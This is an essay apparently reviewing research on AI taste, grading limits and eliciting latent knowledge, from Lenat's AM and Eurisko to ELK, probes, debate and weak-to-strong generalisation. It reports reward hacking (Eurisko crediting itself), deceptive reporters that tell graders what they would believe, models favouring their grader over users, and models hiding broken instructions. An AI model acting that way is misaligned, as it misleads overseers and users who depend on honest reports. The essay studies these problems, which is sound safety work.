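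### Ten failures with a number attached

AI systems do much better at safety research when somebody has already defined a measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that worked as researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

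So models of the same period could outdo experts at reducing a number but could barely tell which of two projects experts would prefer. Someone who accepts the criterion argument would expect this, because people had chosen the ten failures and decided how to measure them, and the agents only had to find methods.

An alternative explanation is that developers have put their effort into tasks with clear scores. Baig and colleagues say that most attempts to automate research have concentrated on fields such as mathematics and software engineering. This explanation overlaps with the criterion argument, since developers favour those fields largely because results there are easy to score. AlphaProof learned from 100 million proofs that a program could check. Ten full-time researchers would need more than 800 years to score 100 million proposals at ten minutes each, and other researchers would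 often disagree with their scores.

The contrast therefore supports a practical version of the criterion argument: systems improve slowly where scoring is expensive and unreliable. It doesn't support the stronger claim that they can't learn such judgement. Testing that claim would require a serious attempt to teach a model this judgement, followed by a test in a field where it had received no such teaching. An author replying to readers of *TASTE* thinks that models would already be much stronger if training on one hard-to-verify test carried over well to others, but is uncertain how far taste learned on checkable research will carry over.

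Researchers can also replace the missing criterion with one they can count. *TastyBench* treats the rate at which a paper gathers citations as a sign of a good project. Leading models predicted this rate poorly, but the benchmark's creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of taste. A model that learned to predict them might learn what is fashionable. Kalaitzidis described this danger in *The Evaluation Trap*, which arises when researchers start to define an ability by the test for it.

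If a company trained a model on human preferences between proposals, the model would learn the taste of the people who gave those preferences. Silver and Sutton's cake recipe example suggests a better reward, based on the results of carrying out the proposals. But someone would still have to decide whether the results were important, which takes much the same judgement that the training was supposed to teach.

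### Systems that set their own problems

Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that choose what to work on, and each program needed some standard for what was interesting.

AM, a program Douglas Lenat described in his 1976 doctoral thesis, started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and roughly 250 rules of thumb for forming new ones. One rule was to look at extreme cases. When AM applied this to the number of divisors a whole number has, it found numbers with very few divisors, the primes, and numbers with unusually many, which Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied in 1915. It also rediscovered Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

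Lenat wrote the rules that decided which of these ideas were interesting. AM did well for a while and then produced little of value. He concluded that rules that worked for sets were less useful for AM's later concepts, and that AM couldn't make new rules to suit them. This is decent evidence that fixed rules for what is interesting can stop a system after a few steps, although AM was tiny by modern standards.

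A program can still produce a question that people find worth answering. Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, made conjectures about networks of linked points. In 1988 Fan Chung proved one of these conjectures in a published paper, showing that the average distance between points in a connected network never exceeds the size of the largest group of points with no direct links among them. A later version of Graffiti kept a conjecture only if it gave a tighter bound than all the earlier ones for at least one known network. Fajtlowicz chose that rule without knowing which conjectures would pass it.

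In the late 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR also produced definitions, including one for numbers that are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, 12 has six divisors, and 6 divides 12. HR then generated the conjecture that every odd number of this kind is a square. The proof takes a line or two, since an odd number is divisible only by odd numbers, and only squares have an odd number of divisors. Colton had chosen the measures HR used to rate its concepts. He later learned that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990.

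Modern systems often use difficulty in place of interest. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one language model both invent programming puzzles and solve them, with a Python interpreter to check the answers. If the model solves a share s of its attempts at a puzzle, it earns this reward for having invented it:

1 − s if s is above 0, and 0 if s is 0

A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts scores 0.875, and one that it always or never solves scores zero. The model improved at mathematics and programming without any puzzles written by people. But the formula doesn't measure whether a puzzle is interesting, so a puzzle can score highly just because it is hard to work out what a pointless program does to a long string of digits.

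*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to pick out tasks that would be interestingly new to an agent, given the ones it has already mastered. The researchers were training agents in simulated worlds with huge numbers of possible tasks, many of them trivial variations on one another. They had given up trying to define what makes a task interesting, and relied on the ideas about it that the model had learned from text people had written. The standard still came from those people, though most of them didn't know their writing was being used to set it.

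In all of these systems, the standard came at least partly from outside the machine. People also get their interests largely from evolution and other people, but unlike AM, they can change their minds about what is interesting as a subject develops.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could change its own rules of thumb. One new rule quickly earned nearly the highest possible rating, and Lenat and his colleagues couldn't see what it was doing to earn it. They eventually found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. They caught this because the rule was short enough to read, but what a neural network learns is not.

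### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a harder version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond from thieves by operating a vault full of sensors and moving parts. The machinery is too complicated for people to follow, so they watch the diamond through a camera. A network called the predictor has learned to forecast what the camera will show after any series of actions, and people choose a series whose forecast looks good.

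A thief could put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the forecast would look fine. But the predictor would probably have to represent the thief and the screen to forecast accurately, so its activations would contain the information that the diamond is gone. The difficulty is getting the system to report that information.

One could train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where people are confident of the answer. But two very different reporters would do well on those cases. A translator would answer according to what the predictor's activations represent about the diamond, while a simulator would give the answer it predicts a person watching the video would believe.

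| What happens | What a viewer believes | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the video shows it | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and the video shows an empty stand | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hides the theft with a screen | It is there | No | Yes |

The answers differ only in the last case, where training favours the simulator. People supply the answers counted as correct, so they will have labelled any hidden theft in the training data "yes". If 10,000 examples include 20 hidden thefts, the translator scores 99.8% and the simulator 100%. The two would tie without those 20 examples, but people can't remove them because they haven't noticed the thefts.

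More careful labelling helps only up to a point. If people installed more cameras or spent a week investigating each example, they would catch many of the thefts that had fooled them. But a reporter could learn to simulate these better-informed people, and it would still answer "yes" whenever a theft would fool even them.

The same thing could happen with concepts. Suppose a chess network has a concept that no player has, and its developers train it to explain its moves by having grandmasters rate the explanations. The grandmasters may rate a familiar explanation that sounds right above a correct one they can't follow. The network would still have the concept, which it learned by winning games, but the ratings would reward it for leaving the concept out of its explanations. In this form, the criterion argument shows a limit on what people can learn from machines, even where it fails to show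 a limit on what machines can learn.

### *Magical Categories*

Yudkowsky had written about a related difficulty in *Magical Categories* (2008), a response to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then making human happiness the goal of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine might satisfy such a goal by filling the universe with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. The training examples would include smiling and frowning people, but nothing to show that a microscopic smiley face doesn't count.

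He also told a story, probably a legend, about a network that learned to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It classified the researchers' pictures perfectly but failed on new ones. The tanks had all been photographed on cloudy days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. "Tank" and "cloudy" gave the same answers on every example, much as the translator and the simulator do.

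Hibbard replied that a machine able to take over the world could surely make distinctions that are trivial for people. Yudkowsky answered that this distinction is trivial for people because they already know what they care about. He called a category "magical" if it seems simple to the people who use it but depends on much that they leave unsaid.

Part of Hibbard's reply looks better now than it did in 2008, because large language models are trained on so much text about happiness that any of them can explain why a molecular smiley face isn't happy. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that GPT-4's sensible judgements about everyday moral questions counted against the older worry that human values would be hard to specify. Yudkowsky and others responded that they had always expected an advanced AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to act accordingly.

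Understanding may not be enough to get truthful answers, as the vault example shows. Even if Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is true and the predictor has exactly the human concept of a diamond, the labels would still fail to pick out the reporter that uses this concept to answer truthfully.

### Training towards the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a similar effect in a real system. They asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to aim for whatever its grader rewards. Ordinary behaviour can't settle this, because a good grader rewards roughly what users and developers want. A model that aims to help its users and one that aims for a high score will therefore do the same things.

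To test whose wishes a model would follow, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model to favor its grader's wishes over other people's when the two conflict. It is less clear how far the result applies to the models people use, since companies normally add safety training and the trend comes from a single run. The result also doesn't show that the model hid information it had. But a model that optimizes for a high score can score well by acting as the simulator does, telling a human grader whatever the grader would think is true.

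Developers now watch for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning considers how its work will be graded or rewarded. The term covers only written reasoning, so a model that considered its grader without mentioning it would not be counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wants it. That is one user's impression, but it fits the results from Epoch and TASTE, where the same model solved hard problems but misjudged what people wanted.

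### Looking for the truth inside the network

Christiano and his colleagues tested remedies by argument. One person proposed a way to train the reporter, and another tried to describe a situation in which that training would still produce a simulator. For example, penalising complicated reporters fails if the predictor represents the world so differently from people that translating is more complicated than simulating a person. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to submit proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes, but no proposal solved the problem, and nobody seems to have since found a method that would work in every case.

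Other researchers have looked for methods that work in practice. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) avoids human labels altogether, so that it can't learn to copy human mistakes. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. A small network called a probe reads a model's activations and assigns a probability p to the statement and q to its negation. Training lowers

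(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises uncertainty. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the two terms add up to 0.01, but if both are 0.5, they add up to 0.25. On average, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that any feature with two opposite values satisfies this formula, not just truth. When they ended some statements with the word "Banana" and others with "Shed", the probe often learned to detect which word was there. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it often learned to predict her opinion, which makes it the kind of simulator the method was designed to avoid.

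*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2023) had more success with labels. The researchers trained models to make systematic mistakes when the prompt mentioned "Bob" and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes on the models' activations for easy questions without "Bob" and tested them on harder questions that mentioned him. The best method closed 75% of the gap between the models' false answers and their true ones. The models evidently still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. But people knew all the answers, and it is uncertain whether a probe would work as well for something nobody knows.

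Another approach leaves the concepts untranslated. Christiano proposed in 2022 that a system could raise an alarm whenever a network produces its usual output for an unusual reason, even if nobody can say what the reason is. For example, the predictor usually forecasts an image of the diamond because the diamond is there. If a screen produces the image instead, the activity inside the network should be different. The alarm would also go off for anything rare but harmless, perhaps including a new idea.

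Some remedies help the scorer instead. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to questions about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real, so the judges had evidence they could trust. A debate about a concept that the judge lacks might contain no such evidence.

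In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had a model follow each answer with a report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded the report separately, based only on its honesty, so admitting a fault did not lower the score for the answer. Across their tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in only 4.4% of cases. But a judge still has to decide whether the report is honest, so this training can't directly reward a model for admitting faults that the judge would never recognise.

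### Why translation might win anyway

Christiano and his colleagues asked whether a training method could fail, and a method that could fail may still work most of the time. A simulator also has to model human beliefs, including how people are fooled, while a translator can use what the predictor already represents. If the predictor's concepts are close to human ones, translating should be easier to learn than simulating. The evidence that AlphaZero represents many human chess concepts is therefore encouraging, but it is least reassuring about concepts that people lack, because those would be the hardest to translate.

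The best experimental case for optimism is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI's researchers let a weak model stand in for the human scorer. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled examples, often wrongly, and they trained GPT-4 on its labels. They measured how much of the possible improvement GPT-4 achieved:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

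The ceiling is GPT-4's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the result is one half. A student that predicted its supervisor's answers, mistakes included, would get a result of zero. On language tasks, when the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for trusting its own confident answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. It therefore used knowledge that its supervisor didn't have. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

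Burns and colleagues warned that language models may copy human mistakes more easily than those of a small network like GPT-2, because training on an enormous amount of human text teaches the models a lot about how people go wrong.

A simpler objection is that somebody can usually open the vault and check. Doctors find out whether patients recover, and investors find out whether a company was sound. If people investigate 1,000 randomly chosen reports out of 100,000 so thoroughly that nothing could fool them, all 1,000 labels will be correct. But if a hidden theft occurs once in a thousand cases, only about one of those labels will distinguish the translator from the simulator. People would do better to investigate the cases where a theft seems most likely, or to stage some thefts themselves. This would work well for diamonds but would be harder for claims whose consequences take decades to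 appear.

Where a verifier exists, developers could also reward an explanation of a new concept by how well a pupil does on new cases after hearing it, instead of having people rate the explanation. A chess explanation that only repeated what grandmasters already believed would get no reward, because their moves wouldn't improve. Press and Golubev's test of chess explanations worked in much this way, with a short program in place of the pupil. The method needs a way to mark the answers, which Stockfish provided for chess but nobody yet has for a pupil's choice of research questions.
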